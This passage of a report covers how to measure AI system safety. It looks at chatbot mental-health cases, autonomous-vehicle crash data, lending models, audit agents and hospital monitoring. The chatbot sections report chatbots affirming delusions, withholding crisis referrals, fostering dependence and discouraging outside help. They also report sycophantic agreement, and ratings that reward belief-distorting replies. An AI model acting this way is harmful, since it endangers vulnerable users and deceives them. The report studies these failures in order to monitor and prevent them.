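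Court records also include reports of chatbots failing users in a crisis. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025, are suing OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT sometimes offered him crisis resources but often did not (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI replied in court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025).

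Both accounts of the referrals could be true. According to the complaint, OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. Even if 100 referrals had each followed a different flagged message, about three-quarters of the flagged messages would have received no referral. A count of referrals is therefore a poor indicator unless it is reported with the number of occasions when a referral was needed.

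Other lawsuits concern dependence. Daily Journal's *OpenAI sued over chatbot's alleged role in young woman's suicide* covers a claim that ChatGPT discouraged a user from seeking outside help and deepened her isolation. In a conversation quoted by 404 Media, ChatGPT told a man distressed about a break-up to "keep coming back here when you need". A single message like this could be ordinary kindness, so a monitor would have to look for a pattern of similar messages.

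These cases suggest five candidate indicators.

| Behaviour | Possible indicator |
|---|---|
| Agreement with a delusion | Share of replies to delusional statements that affirm the belief |
| Failure to direct a person in crisis to help | Share of messages showing suicidal intent to which the reply offers no route to human help |
| Weakening of safeguards | Rise in the share of unsafe replies between the early and late parts of the same conversation |
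| Signs of dependence | Share of replies that present the chatbot as a substitute for other people; users whose sessions grow longer and later at night |
| Advice against treatment | Share of replies about a prescribed drug that discourage it without referring the user to the prescriber |

The third indicator compares parts of the same conversation because people in distress may talk for longer. Comparing long conversations with short ones would therefore confuse a change in the chatbot with a difference between users.

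None of the cases shows how often these behaviours occur. Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) cites a survey in which about half of American adults and 64% of teenagers used chatbots, but nobody knows how many users were harmed without a doctor or lawyer hearing of it. Incident databases can also overstate the evidence that a chatbot caused harm. OECD's *Teenager Dies by Suicide After ChatGPT Provides Harmful Advice* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an international incident monitor, asserts that the chatbot's failure "directly contributed" to a British teenager's death. Because that judgement came from a language model, the entry alone does not confirm that the chatbot caused harm.

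### Collusion and ordinary agreeableness

Psychiatrists call the failure in the manic man's conversation collusion, which *When AI Colludes* (Tahseen, 2026) defines as a clinician accepting an unreliable account without checking it against observation, information from relatives or known patterns of illness. It is an error even when the patient is honest, because a manic patient may sincerely report never having felt better.

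Tahseen names three conditions for something similar in an AI system: nobody has assessed how reliable the user's account is, training or design rewards agreement with it, and nothing checks it against other evidence. The manic man's partner and a friend were worried enough to take him to hospital, but the conversation did not include that evidence.

AI researchers use "sycophancy" for ordinary agreeableness, a tendency to side with users even against the system's own evidence. A chatbot that gives in to someone who insists that 7 × 8 is 54 is sycophantic, whatever that person's mental state. Collusion is accepting a user's account when their mental state may make it unreliable. For example, a user who has not slept for six nights asks for help launching a new career, and the chatbot writes a sober, competent plan. The plan contains no flattery or factual errors, but the chatbot has accepted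 an account that a psychiatrist would question.

The two therefore need different tests. The planted falsehoods in the experiments described earlier measure deference to a claim known to be wrong. A test for collusion would include warning signs, such as lost sleep or alarmed relatives, and measure how often the chatbot asks about them or suggests involving someone else. It would also need true accounts that sound strange, such as one from someone who really is being followed. Otherwise, a chatbot that doubted everyone would get a perfect score, even though it would fail people who need to be believed. Tahseen makes the same point about clinicians, whose task is to test an account, not to disbelieve it.

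Users' ratings are a poor safeguard here. Tahseen cites a study of about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, which looked for replies that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Among conversations with feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. Conversations with feedback are unrepresentative, and the study could not confirm that anyone had come to believe something false. But a provider that trained on these ratings would risk rewarding collusion.

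Tahseen's argument is conceptual, and it is still unknown whether chatbots would be safer if psychiatrists were involved in training them. The comparison with a clinician is also limited because a chatbot has no professional duty to a particular patient.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

Case reports lack a count of all conversations, which providers have. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated the percentages of users who show signs of distress in a given week. Platformer converted these into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users.

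| Sign | Share of weekly users | People | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The groups overlap, so the rows cannot be added together. The rows also do not measure harm caused by ChatGPT, since many of these people would have been unwell anyway.

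OpenAI classified conversations with automated detection tools, using written guides to the signs of each problem. Outside mental-health experts had reviewed the guides. OpenAI did not publish the tools' sensitivity or specificity, and warned that small differences in measurement can greatly change figures for such rare events. Suppose the 0.07% is the share of users flagged, and the tools catch 80% of those with real signs. If they wrongly flag 0.03% of everyone else (a specificity of 99.97%), the true share is 0.05%, or 400,000 people. If they wrongly flag 0.06% (a specificity of 99.94%), the true share is about 0.0125%, or 100,000 people.

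OpenAI also reported that clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time on whether a reply from the model was desirable. They were not judging whether a user was psychotic or suicidal, so this figure does not validate the prevalence estimates. The agreement is also weaker after allowing for chance. Kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54 if clinicians considered half of the replies undesirable, and between 0.09 and 0.28 if they considered only a fifth undesirable.

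The clinicians compared more than 1,800 replies and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the updated GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. OpenAI estimated that, in ordinary use, the update had reduced replies falling short of its standards by 65% to 80%, depending on the problem. It gave no absolute rates, so a 65% reduction could mean a fall from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%. If each of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal intent received one relevant reply a week, 84,000 would get a poor reply at the 7% rate and 8,400 at the 0.7% rate.

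These remain estimates for autumn 2025. OpenAI cautioned that future figures may not be comparable because its definitions and tools will change.

### Scoring a conversation across many turns

Most safety tests score a single reply or the last reply in a short exchange. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin (2026) argues that such tests miss how risk builds up. Harmful conversations can run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations. Morrin describes several tests that follow a conversation over more exchanges.

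| Test | Length | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| psychosis-bench | 12 turns | Confirmation of delusions, help with harmful plans and offers of safety advice |
| SIM-VAIL | Up to 10 turns | Risk at each turn for simulated users with five kinds of vulnerability |
| OpenAI's self-harm test | 40 turns | Share of desirable replies as the conversation grows |
| Anthropic's self-harm test | Apparently 15 turns | Overall share of appropriate replies |

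In psychosis-bench, an AI judge scores each reply 0 for bringing the user back to reality, 1 for perpetuating the delusion and 2 for amplifying it. Plotting the scores shows when a model starts to go along with the user, which a single final grade would not. In OpenAI's test, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as conversations grew longer, while the October version remained more stable.

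OpenAI says its latest models are over 95% reliable in long conversations, but the meaning of that figure depends on whether it applies to each reply or to a whole conversation. If each reply had a 95% chance of being acceptable and errors were independent, only about 13% of conversations with 40 model replies would contain no bad replies.

These tests show that turn-by-turn scoring is practical, but they are weaker evidence that the scores are accurate. Clinicians often disagree about a single reply, and whether a reply feeds a delusion can depend on something the user wrote 30 messages earlier. An AI judge also has to notice omissions, such as a missing offer of help, and AI judges did this poorly when they checked clinical notes. Any indicator needs blinded clinician review, which would therefore have to cover long conversations turn by turn and compare where each clinician first saw a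 problem.

Scoring also requires a definition of a good ending. A chatbot that refuses to continue as soon as someone mentions suicide produces no harmful text, so it could do well on a test of harmful replies. Morrin compares this to a psychotherapist walking out of the room, and cites research on crisis lines suggesting that an abrupt disconnection can interrupt recovery. An indicator could instead record whether the chatbot stayed in the conversation, offered a way to reach human help and returned to the subject later.

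Even a perfectly accurate score for the text would not measure the person's state. Two people can write similar messages while one is calm and the other is in danger, and some of the highest-risk patients say the least. Morrin therefore proposes asking users how certain they feel and whether they would consider contrary evidence, and following up on their sleep and behaviour. Clinicians would also report suspected cases, and patients could donate transcripts for researchers to link to health records. Tahseen suggests that psychiatrists routinely ask about chatbot use, which would uncover more unreported cases.

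### The privacy objection

All of these indicators require a person or software to examine very private conversations. People may confide in a chatbot because no other person is listening. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who disclosed her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. Monitoring might have detected the danger when nobody else could, but she might not have told the chatbot at all if she had expected the company to alert someone.

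False alarms strengthen the objection. In the first of the two calculations above, the tool would wrongly flag about 240,000 people a week, more than two in five of those it flagged. Showing them a helpline number would do most of them little harm, but an unexpected police visit could be harmful.

One reply is that providers already scan conversations. According to the Raine complaint, as described by Tech Policy Press, OpenAI's systems scored messages in real time, rating 181 above 50% confidence for self-harm content and 23 above 90%. If that is right, the system detected the danger many times, and the user had already lost privacy without getting an adequate response. This strongly supports acting on existing flags but gives little reason to collect more data.

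A better reply is that monitoring should intrude only as far as its purpose requires. To track a trend, a provider needs only weekly totals, which software can produce without staff reading every conversation. To help an individual at risk, the provider can change the chatbot's response without telling anyone. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI had begun sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to models that reason before they answer, and was letting users add trusted contacts. Briefly's news summary, *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*, reports that the company said at the time that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy.

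Validating an indicator still means reading some conversations. Morrin's proposal would collect transcripts donated with consent, remove names, store identifiers separately and restrict access to a secure research system. This protects donors well, and researchers could use the transcripts to test how well a tool recognises delusions. But estimating how common delusions are would require a random sample of users' conversations, including those of people who might have refused consent.

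## Indicators in driving, lending and business agents

Most driverless car companies' public records still can't show whose cars are safest, even though driving should be the easiest field in which to calculate incident rates. Fleets record every mile they drive, and a collision is usually obvious at once.

### Disengagements and crash reports

Since 2014, California has required companies that test self-driving cars on its roads to report disengagements, in which a safety driver takes control because of a technical failure or another concern. According to the state Department of Motor Vehicles' notice *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), test cars covered more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025.

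A disengagement is a weak sign of danger. A careful driver takes over before anyone knows whether it was necessary, so a company that tells its drivers to be cautious will report more disengagements. A company can also lower its count by testing on easy roads. The California DMV warned that the reports were not designed for comparing companies. It has now dropped the reporting requirement because disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights", according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*.

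California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the replacement rules in April. They cover system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and miles travelled. A takeover now counts only if the driver was responding to a malfunction. The February proposal defined a hard-braking event as a loss of at least 3 metres per second of speed, with deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. Two engineers with the same log would get the same count of these events, whereas takeovers depended on the driver's judgement.

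Crashes are a more direct indicator of harm. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, requires a report if a car's automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of certain crashes. These include crashes that kill someone, strike a pedestrian or cyclist, set off an airbag or lead to a tow. Reports on the most severe crashes are due within five days, and reports on lesser ones are due monthly.

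*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) assembles 2,450 separate crashes from the resulting database and documents several ways that counting its rows can give misleading results.

- Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, enters "none" as the type of driver in its driverless cars, but its former rival Cruise entered "remote". Of the 456 crashes from 2021 to 2024 marked "none", 455 were Waymo's.
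- Tow trucks removed only the automated car in 791 crashes and the other vehicle in 159. Operators recover any car that cannot resume driving itself, so a tow is a poor sign of severity.
- Operators write the crash descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but a language model that read the descriptions reached that conclusion in only seven.

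Jang compared the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers, and the share of single-vehicle crashes was also much lower. This comparison shows how the types of crashes differ, but a fleet with a reassuring mix could still crash too often.

### Four mismatches

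*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that compliance data does not work as a ranking because regulators collected it for another purpose. The paper identifies four mismatches between the data and the rankings based on it. It proposes an evaluation contract, a written statement of the assumptions that someone must accept before treating operational data as evidence for a comparison.

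| Mismatch | Example in driving | What the contract must state |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | A disengagement records a driver's caution as well as the car's failures | The capability being compared, and why the event reflects it |
| Exposure | A fleet with ten times the miles has more chances to crash | The denominator |
| Domain | One company drives in quiet suburbs and another in a city centre | The roads, places and conditions the claim covers |
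| Capture | Companies code and describe the same kind of crash differently | How events enter the data, who can see them and who chose the comparison |

An evaluator should first write down the claim, such as "company A's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers in Phoenix", and then ask what data would support it. Evaluators who start with whatever data exist tend to make claims that the data can't support.

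A hospital that applied the same four checks would not rank two AI scribes by complaint counts. Complaints partly reflect how demanding the users are, the busier scribe will receive more of them, one scribe may serve a harder specialty, and one may have a complaint button that is easier to use. Lin and colleagues argue for a position but give no safety estimates, so it is still unknown whether evaluators who write such a contract reach better conclusions.

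### Crashes per mile

Two recent analyses solve the exposure problem for Waymo, the only operator that publishes enough mileage data. One is Waymo's own. The other, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), is by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is independent of Waymo. They read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Only 159 of 736 crashes met this standard, because companies had been required to report even trivial contact.

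| | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | About 50 million, 2021–2024 | 271.3 million, to June 2026 |
| Outcome | Crashes worth reporting to the police | Crashes with any reported injury |
| Waymo's rate per million miles | 1.28 | 0.67 |
| Human rate per million miles | 4.06 | 3.77 |
| Difference | 68% lower | 82% lower |

Teoh and colleagues' 95% confidence interval runs from 60% to 75% lower than the human rate. Their human rate pools all human miles, although Waymo drove mostly in Phoenix and San Francisco. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there hardly changes the result (67% lower). But in individual cities, Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, where it had only two such crashes.

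Waymo takes its crash counts from the federal reports and publishes the underlying data, so outsiders can check its arithmetic. Its benchmark uses police-reported crashes in the same counties, leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers never report. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo reports 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than the benchmark predicts, or about three instead of 58.

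The choice of benchmark matters most in San Francisco. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes there at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the remaining difference is probably geographic, since Teoh and colleagues use the whole urban area and Waymo gives more weight to the dense centre. Waymo's cars had a lower crash rate than either benchmark, but the estimated reduction is 90% in one analysis and 76% in the other.

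Empty cars also make the injury figures look better. In the driverless crashes Teoh and colleagues studied, nearly half of the Waymo cars had nobody inside. In the crashes Jang compared, 14% of those involving an empty driverless car caused an injury, against 44% of those involving a driverless car with passengers and 66% of human drivers' crashes. An indicator based on injuries therefore partly measures how many people were present.

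Fatal crashes are too rare to compare over Waymo's 50 million miles. Human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' data had about one per 45 million miles. At that rate Waymo would have had about one, so its record of none is weak evidence that its fatal crash rate is lower.

These results cannot be extended to other companies because their mileage is not public. Producing them also took a lot of manual work, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that the federal data cannot support continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

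### Near misses

Because crashes are rare, safety engineers also count near misses. The most common measure is time to collision, which *Enhancing Mixed Traffic Flow with Platoon Control and Lane Management* defines as the time left before two vehicles collide if neither changes speed or course:

time to collision = gap between the vehicles / (speed of the rear vehicle − speed of the front vehicle)

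If a car travelling at 15 metres per second is 20 metres behind one travelling at 10 metres per second, its time to collision is four seconds. The measure applies only when the rear car is faster. Analysts count a near miss when the time to collision drops below a threshold such as 1.5 seconds.

A count of near misses is not yet a crash risk, as *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) points out. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes, supplies the missing step. Analysts fit a curve to the shortest times to collision and extend it to zero, the point at which the vehicles touch. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) then scales the result up to a year:

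crashes per year = chance of a collision during the observation period × (hours in a year / hours observed)

If the curve gives a 0.1% chance of a collision in 100 hours at an intersection, the prediction is 0.088 crashes a year, or one about every 11 years. The method needs no crash records, and the paper cites studies in which it predicted crash frequency better than regression did. But it assumes that crashes are the far end of the same curve as near misses. A crash caused by a driver who never saw the other car may have no near misses before it.

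Hard braking has more direct support. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026) compared braking data from phones and vehicles with police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. Road segments with more hard braking had more crashes, even after adjustment for road class, ramps and changes in the number of lanes. However, the braking data came from a recent month and the crash data from several earlier years, so the study shows that hard braking and crashes occur in the same places, but it doesn't show that braking gives advance warning.

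It also compares roads rather than drivers. An automated car that brakes hard whenever its system has low confidence might record more of these events but have fewer crashes. California's new indicator will therefore need its own test against crash data before anyone uses it to compare fleets.

### Lending: shifts, overrides and approval rates

A bank that lends using a credit-scoring model has to wait much longer to find out whether it was right. Lenders commonly define default as a payment 90 days overdue within one or two years of the loan. In the meantime they watch whether the applicants still resemble those on whom the model was built, using the population stability index:

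index = Σ (current share − original share) × ln(current share / original share)

The sum runs over bands of the credit score.

| Score band | Original share | Current share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 35% | 0.084 |
| Middle | 50% | 45% | 0.005 |
| High | 30% | 20% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.130 |

By convention, a value below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 a moderate change and anything higher a large one. These cut-offs don't depend on sample size. With ten bands and only 100 applications a month, chance alone produces an average value of about 0.09, so a small lender would often see a "moderate" change in a stable population.

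Like other measures of input shift, the index cannot show whether the model still predicts well. If a recession makes borrowers at every score more likely to default, the scores may not change, and the index could stay near zero while losses rise.

Overrides are more informative in lending than in most clinics, because some of them produce an outcome that tests the decision. Suppose loan officers approve 200 applicants whom the model would have rejected, with an average predicted default risk of 10%. If eight default instead of the expected 20, the officers are probably using information the model lacks. In their 2011 guidance on model risk, US bank regulators treated a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved on the model, as a sign that the model might need rebuilding.

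When a loan officer rejects someone the model would have approved, the lender cannot check whether the override was right, because that person never gets the chance to repay. The lender cannot check the model's own rejections for the same reason.

A third indicator, used to check fairness, is the approval-rate ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by a comparison group's. If a lender approves 45% of one group and 60% of the other, the ratio is 0.75. Many analysts investigate ratios below 0.8, a rule of thumb from US employment guidelines of 1978. A low ratio is a reason to compare similar applicants from each group. It does not by itself show discrimination, because it may reflect differences in income or debt.

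The ratio of approval rates can also hide a disparity. Approval rates of 96% and 99% give a reassuring ratio of 0.97, but the first group is rejected four times as often as the second. The ratio is unstable for small groups. If the true approval rate is 60% for everyone, a lender with 20 applicants a month from one group will see a ratio below 0.8 about one month in eight.

In July 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, stopped examining them for practices that disadvantage a group without intent to discriminate. Banks can still track this ratio, but US rules restrict asking about race for most loans other than mortgages, so analysts often have to estimate race from names and addresses.

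### Business agents

Companies are now giving AI agents multi-step office work such as auditing invoices. The right answer in this work is often a matter of professional judgement, so there may never be an outcome label. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) propose three kinds of measure that do not depend on outcome labels.

Quality is whether the result is correct and grounded in the documents. Suitability is whether the agent did the task in the right way. An agent that finds the right total can still fail on suitability if it skipped a required check or ignored the auditor's instructions. Efficiency is how much time, computing power and human correction the agent needed to produce the result.

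They also track variation between runs, using the standard deviation of a measure divided by its mean. An agent that averages 87% by scoring between 85% and 89% every time is easier to supervise than one that alternates between perfect work and serious failure.

To decide which findings people should see, Boston and colleagues adapt failure mode and effects analysis. Usually, a team scores each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and how hard it is to detect, then multiplies the scores. An agent that occasionally invents an invoice might score 10 × 2 × 3 = 60, and one that constantly misformats dates might score 2 × 10 × 3 = 60. Because very different failures can get the same score, many teams look at severity first. Boston and colleagues replace detectability with exposure, which is how much of the system a failure affects, but used severity alone in their experiment.

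In the experiment, an early-stage audit agent ran 220 times on synthetic documents from 120 fictional companies. For 100 of the companies, the agent processed a clean set of documents and a set with one planted error. The agent had two known faults. It read every document as an invoice, and the step that should have compared documents received none.

| Monitor | Findings | Variation between runs | Sent to a person |
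|---|---|---|---|
| Within a run | 10,136 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Across runs | 97 | 1.25 | 23 |
| Structure of the system | 220 | 0.00 | 220 |

Variation did not reveal the planted errors, although the researchers had expected it to. Runs with and without an error looked the same because the invoice fault produced about 46 findings in every run, which masked everything else. This negative result is the most useful part of the study, because it suggests that a team should repair faults in how a system's parts connect before trusting any indicator of subtler errors.

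The positive results are weaker. Sorting by severity cut the findings that people had to read from 10,453 to 243, but 220 of the 243 came from hidden files that the test software had counted by mistake. The other 23 may have deserved attention, but the study does not establish that any pointed to a harmful error. The designers had also given each monitor a suggested severity in advance, so the reduction largely reflects their settings.

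The high variation across runs is also less meaningful than it looks. Those monitors reported something in 41% of runs, and any yes-or-no event with that frequency has a coefficient of variation of 1.2, however steady the system is. The agent also never processed the same set of documents twice, so differences between documents are mixed with differences in its behaviour. Repeating the same task several times would separate them. Four of the five researchers work for Reins AI, and the study includes no data from a system in real use.

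### How the fields compare with medicine

| | Speed of outcome labels | Clarity of harm | Known exposure | Who holds the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Hours to a year | Often disputed | Known within a hospital, rarely in public databases | Hospital and supplier |
| Driving | Usually immediate | Clear for crashes, less so for near misses | Miles, public mainly for Waymo | Operator |
| Lending | One to two years | Clear for defaults, disputed for unfair rejections | Every application | Lender |
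| Business agents | Varies, sometimes never | Often a matter of judgement | Every run, if someone logs it | The company using the agent, its supplier or both |

Indicators in all four fields can be defined by specifying the hazard, the denominator and the response, but thresholds from one field cannot simply be applied in another. A population stability index of 0.25 has no agreed meaning for chest X-rays, and a time to collision of 1.5 seconds has no clinical counterpart. Evidence that an indicator is valid for one purpose also does not establish that it is valid for another, since hard braking can predict crashes on a stretch of road without predicting which fleet is safer.

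In medicine, as in lending, acting on a prediction changes or hides the outcome that would have tested it. Collision records for cars do not have this problem. Hospitals therefore cannot produce an equivalent of the crash rate per mile just by counting alerts or notes, even when the count is exact.

In every field, the organisation with the best data also has a stake in the result. Lin and colleagues do not want to exclude operators, since only Waymo could have supplied its mileage. They ask for open definitions, outside audits and controlled access to the data. They want developers to plan for these before deployment, because exposure that nobody recorded at the time may be impossible to reconstruct.

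## What hospitals and regulators do with indicators

Most US hospitals that use predictive AI report checking it after launch, but it is less clear how thorough the checks are. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyses an American Hospital Association survey. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI through their electronic health records. The table covers the 1,587 hospitals that did.

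| Check | All or most models | Some or few models | Did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 58% | 20% | 18% |

Only about 3% of hospitals said they did no checks after launch. Six times as many did not know, although the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's IT. A hospital that had evaluated a model only once could also say it did checks, so the share that monitor continuously is probably lower than the share that reported checks. About half of the hospitals invited did not respond.

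The reported figures also depend on how researchers count. In the 2023 survey, 80% of hospitals checked at least a few models for accuracy. A University of Minnesota research brief on the same survey gives 61% for accuracy and 44% for bias, close to Chang and colleagues' figures for hospitals that checked all or most of their models.

Evidence about manufacturers is weaker. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after launch. The figure appears to come from Muralidharan and colleagues' 2024 review of 692 devices, in which 9.0% of the FDA's public approval documents included a prospective study for post-market surveillance. A manufacturer can monitor a device without mentioning it in those documents, so the figure is better evidence of poor disclosure than of absent monitoring.

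Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved clinicians in development, but none reported a formal way for them to keep overseeing the system after launch. Yesil concludes that monitoring was "entirely absent". This goes too far, because a study can leave out oversight that exists. Even if all 12 hospitals lacked such oversight and were a random sample, up to 22% of deployments elsewhere could still have it.

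Monitoring matters more because pre-launch evidence is often limited. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials.

### Logging every use

To investigate an AI system, a hospital needs a record of what the system did. *A global log for medical AI* proposes MedLog, a standard record with nine fields that software creates each time someone uses a medical AI model.

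| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Header | Time, server and event number |
| Model | Name and exact version |
| User | The person or program that called the model |
| Target | The patient or insurance claim concerned |
| Inputs | The data or prompt, or a pointer to them |
| Internal artifacts (optional) | Retrieved documents, reasoning traces, uncertainty estimates |
| Outputs | What the user saw |
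| Outcomes | What staff did and what happened to the patient |
| Feedback | Users' ratings and comments |

The software fills in the first five fields when the model starts, so a record exists even if the model fails. It adds the remaining fields as they become available, since labels can arrive late. Hospitals can limit storage by keeping full detail after an update and only a sample at other times.

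The developers tested MedLog in four places.

| Use | Patients | Records | A finding from the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care alerts, Bern | 212 | 223,840 | 16.5% of alarms came in the first hour after admission |
| Tetanus monitoring with a wearable sensor, Ho Chi Minh City | 15 | 3,406 | Alerts stayed frequent while patients were recovering |
| Sepsis quality reporting, San Diego | 60 | 3,766 | Repeated answers to the same question agreed 95.4% of the time |
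| Missed-appointment predictions, New York | 791,319 | 2,914,264 | The model badly underestimated missed evening appointments |

Clinicians in Bern complained of many alarms in the first hour after admission, and the log matched their account. That hour makes up only about 1% of the monitored time. The alarms were about as common in patients who stayed stable as in those who later deteriorated, and doctors were usually at the bedside anyway, so the hospital stopped sending doctors alarms from that hour.

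The Bern log also contained evidence of a fault that clinicians could not see. The model uses a blood test for lactate, which helps to detect failing circulation. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last lactate test was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. A clinician could mistake the drop in score for an improvement in the patient. Tests before deployment had found only a minor effect because they excluded periods with missing measurements. A hospital could use the age of the last lactate result as an operational signal and hide or mark scores based on old results.

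These deployments show that event logs can reveal faults in very different systems. They did not compare patients' outcomes with and without logging.

### Owners, schedules and stop rules

Monitoring logs are useful only if someone reads them. In its 2026 guidance, the Royal College of Radiologists advises each department to name one person to be responsible for monitoring and to report regularly to the clinical director. In the US survey, 74% of hospitals held more than one group accountable for evaluating AI, and a quarter held four groups accountable. Several groups can contribute different expertise, but if no specific person has to respond to an alarm, each group may assume that another will.

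The owner's first job is to make an inventory. UK radiation rules require hospitals to list any software that helps to interpret images made with ionising radiation, including its current version and the year they installed it. The year is too imprecise for investigating a sudden change, so a hospital should also record the date of each update.

The next step is to set a baseline. The College describes an audit of a tool that detects pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) on chest X-rays. The tool first runs in shadow mode, and reviewers compare its findings with radiologists' reports. They repeat the audit once the tool is live. The College recommends regular audits for high-risk uses like this one and lighter checks for low-risk ones, but leaves the frequency, sample size and alarm limits to each hospital.

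In the College's example, disagreement between the tool and radiologists rises from 3% to 8% over two audits, so the department reviews the affected cases and monitors more closely. The right response also depends on the sample size. In an audit of 50 cases, 8% is only four disagreements, and an unchanged tool would produce at least that many about 6% of the time. In an audit of 200 cases, 8% would be strong evidence of a change.

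A stop rule states in advance when to escalate the response. The College suggests temporary suspension as one option, and the review *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends a rollback plan for high-risk uses. The table gives an example of a full set of rules for the pneumothorax tool.

| Step | Example of a trigger | Action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check | Disagreement crosses the control chart's limit | Look for data faults and recent updates within two days | Monitoring lead |
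| Restrict | Errors cluster in one patient group | Stop using the tool for that group and review its recent cases | Monitoring lead and head of radiology |
| Suspend | Sensitivity falls below the agreed minimum, or an error that could recur causes serious harm | Turn the tool off and use the fallback procedure | Any senior radiologist on duty |
| Restart | Staff have fixed the cause and the tool passes a test on local scans | Run it in shadow mode, then live | Clinical director |

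Hospitals and regulators should suspend a tool quickly and restart it slowly, because wrongly suspending a tool usually does less harm than leaving a dangerous one running. Suspension can do more harm when staff have come to rely on the tool, so a stop rule needs a fallback that staff have practised. In a hypothetical case from the College, a radiographer notices a brain bleed on a child's scan but tells nobody, assuming that the AI triage tool will flag it. The tool is not approved for children, and the report comes hours late. The department keeps the tool for adults and moves every child's head scan to the top of the reading list.

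### One alarm from signal to decision

The College also describes a breast-screening site where an alarm led to a repair. After a routine software upgrade to the mammography machines, the AI tool began recommending that nearly half of the women be recalled for further tests, three times as many as before.

A clinic can detect a sharp rise in recalls without outcome labels. If it screens 100 women a day, it would normally expect about 17 recalls, with an upper control limit of about 28, so nearly 50 would stand out on the first day.

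A sudden rise in cancer could not explain a tripling, and the timing suggested that the upgrade was the cause. Analysis showed that the new software had changed the images' contrast and processing, and the AI was highly sensitive to both. The AI itself had not changed, so a hospital that tracked only updates to its AI products would have missed the cause.

The team then set a new recall threshold for the upgraded machines. Leaving the tool unchanged risked overwhelming staff with false positives, and switching it off would have lost any benefit it provided. Before relying on a new threshold, a hospital has to check that the tool still catches cancers, because raising the threshold always lowers the recall rate, even if the tool then misses cancers. At this site, the recall rate returned to the expected level and sensitivity stayed high, including for cancers that appeared between screening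 rounds.

An alarm can also lead to no change. In Bern, a CUSUM chart tracked the gap in AUROC between men and women over 18-day periods. In February 2026 it reached 0.231, just above its limit of 0.225, and then fell. The MedLog developers attributed the alarm to small numbers, which is plausible because each period included only about ten women. They had also set the limit using just two periods of data.

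However, over the whole deployment the model was less accurate for women than for men (AUROC 0.81 against 0.87). A control chart detects a change from its baseline, so it can miss a gap that was there from the start. The hospital would need a separate minimum standard for each group.

### Matching the response to the drift

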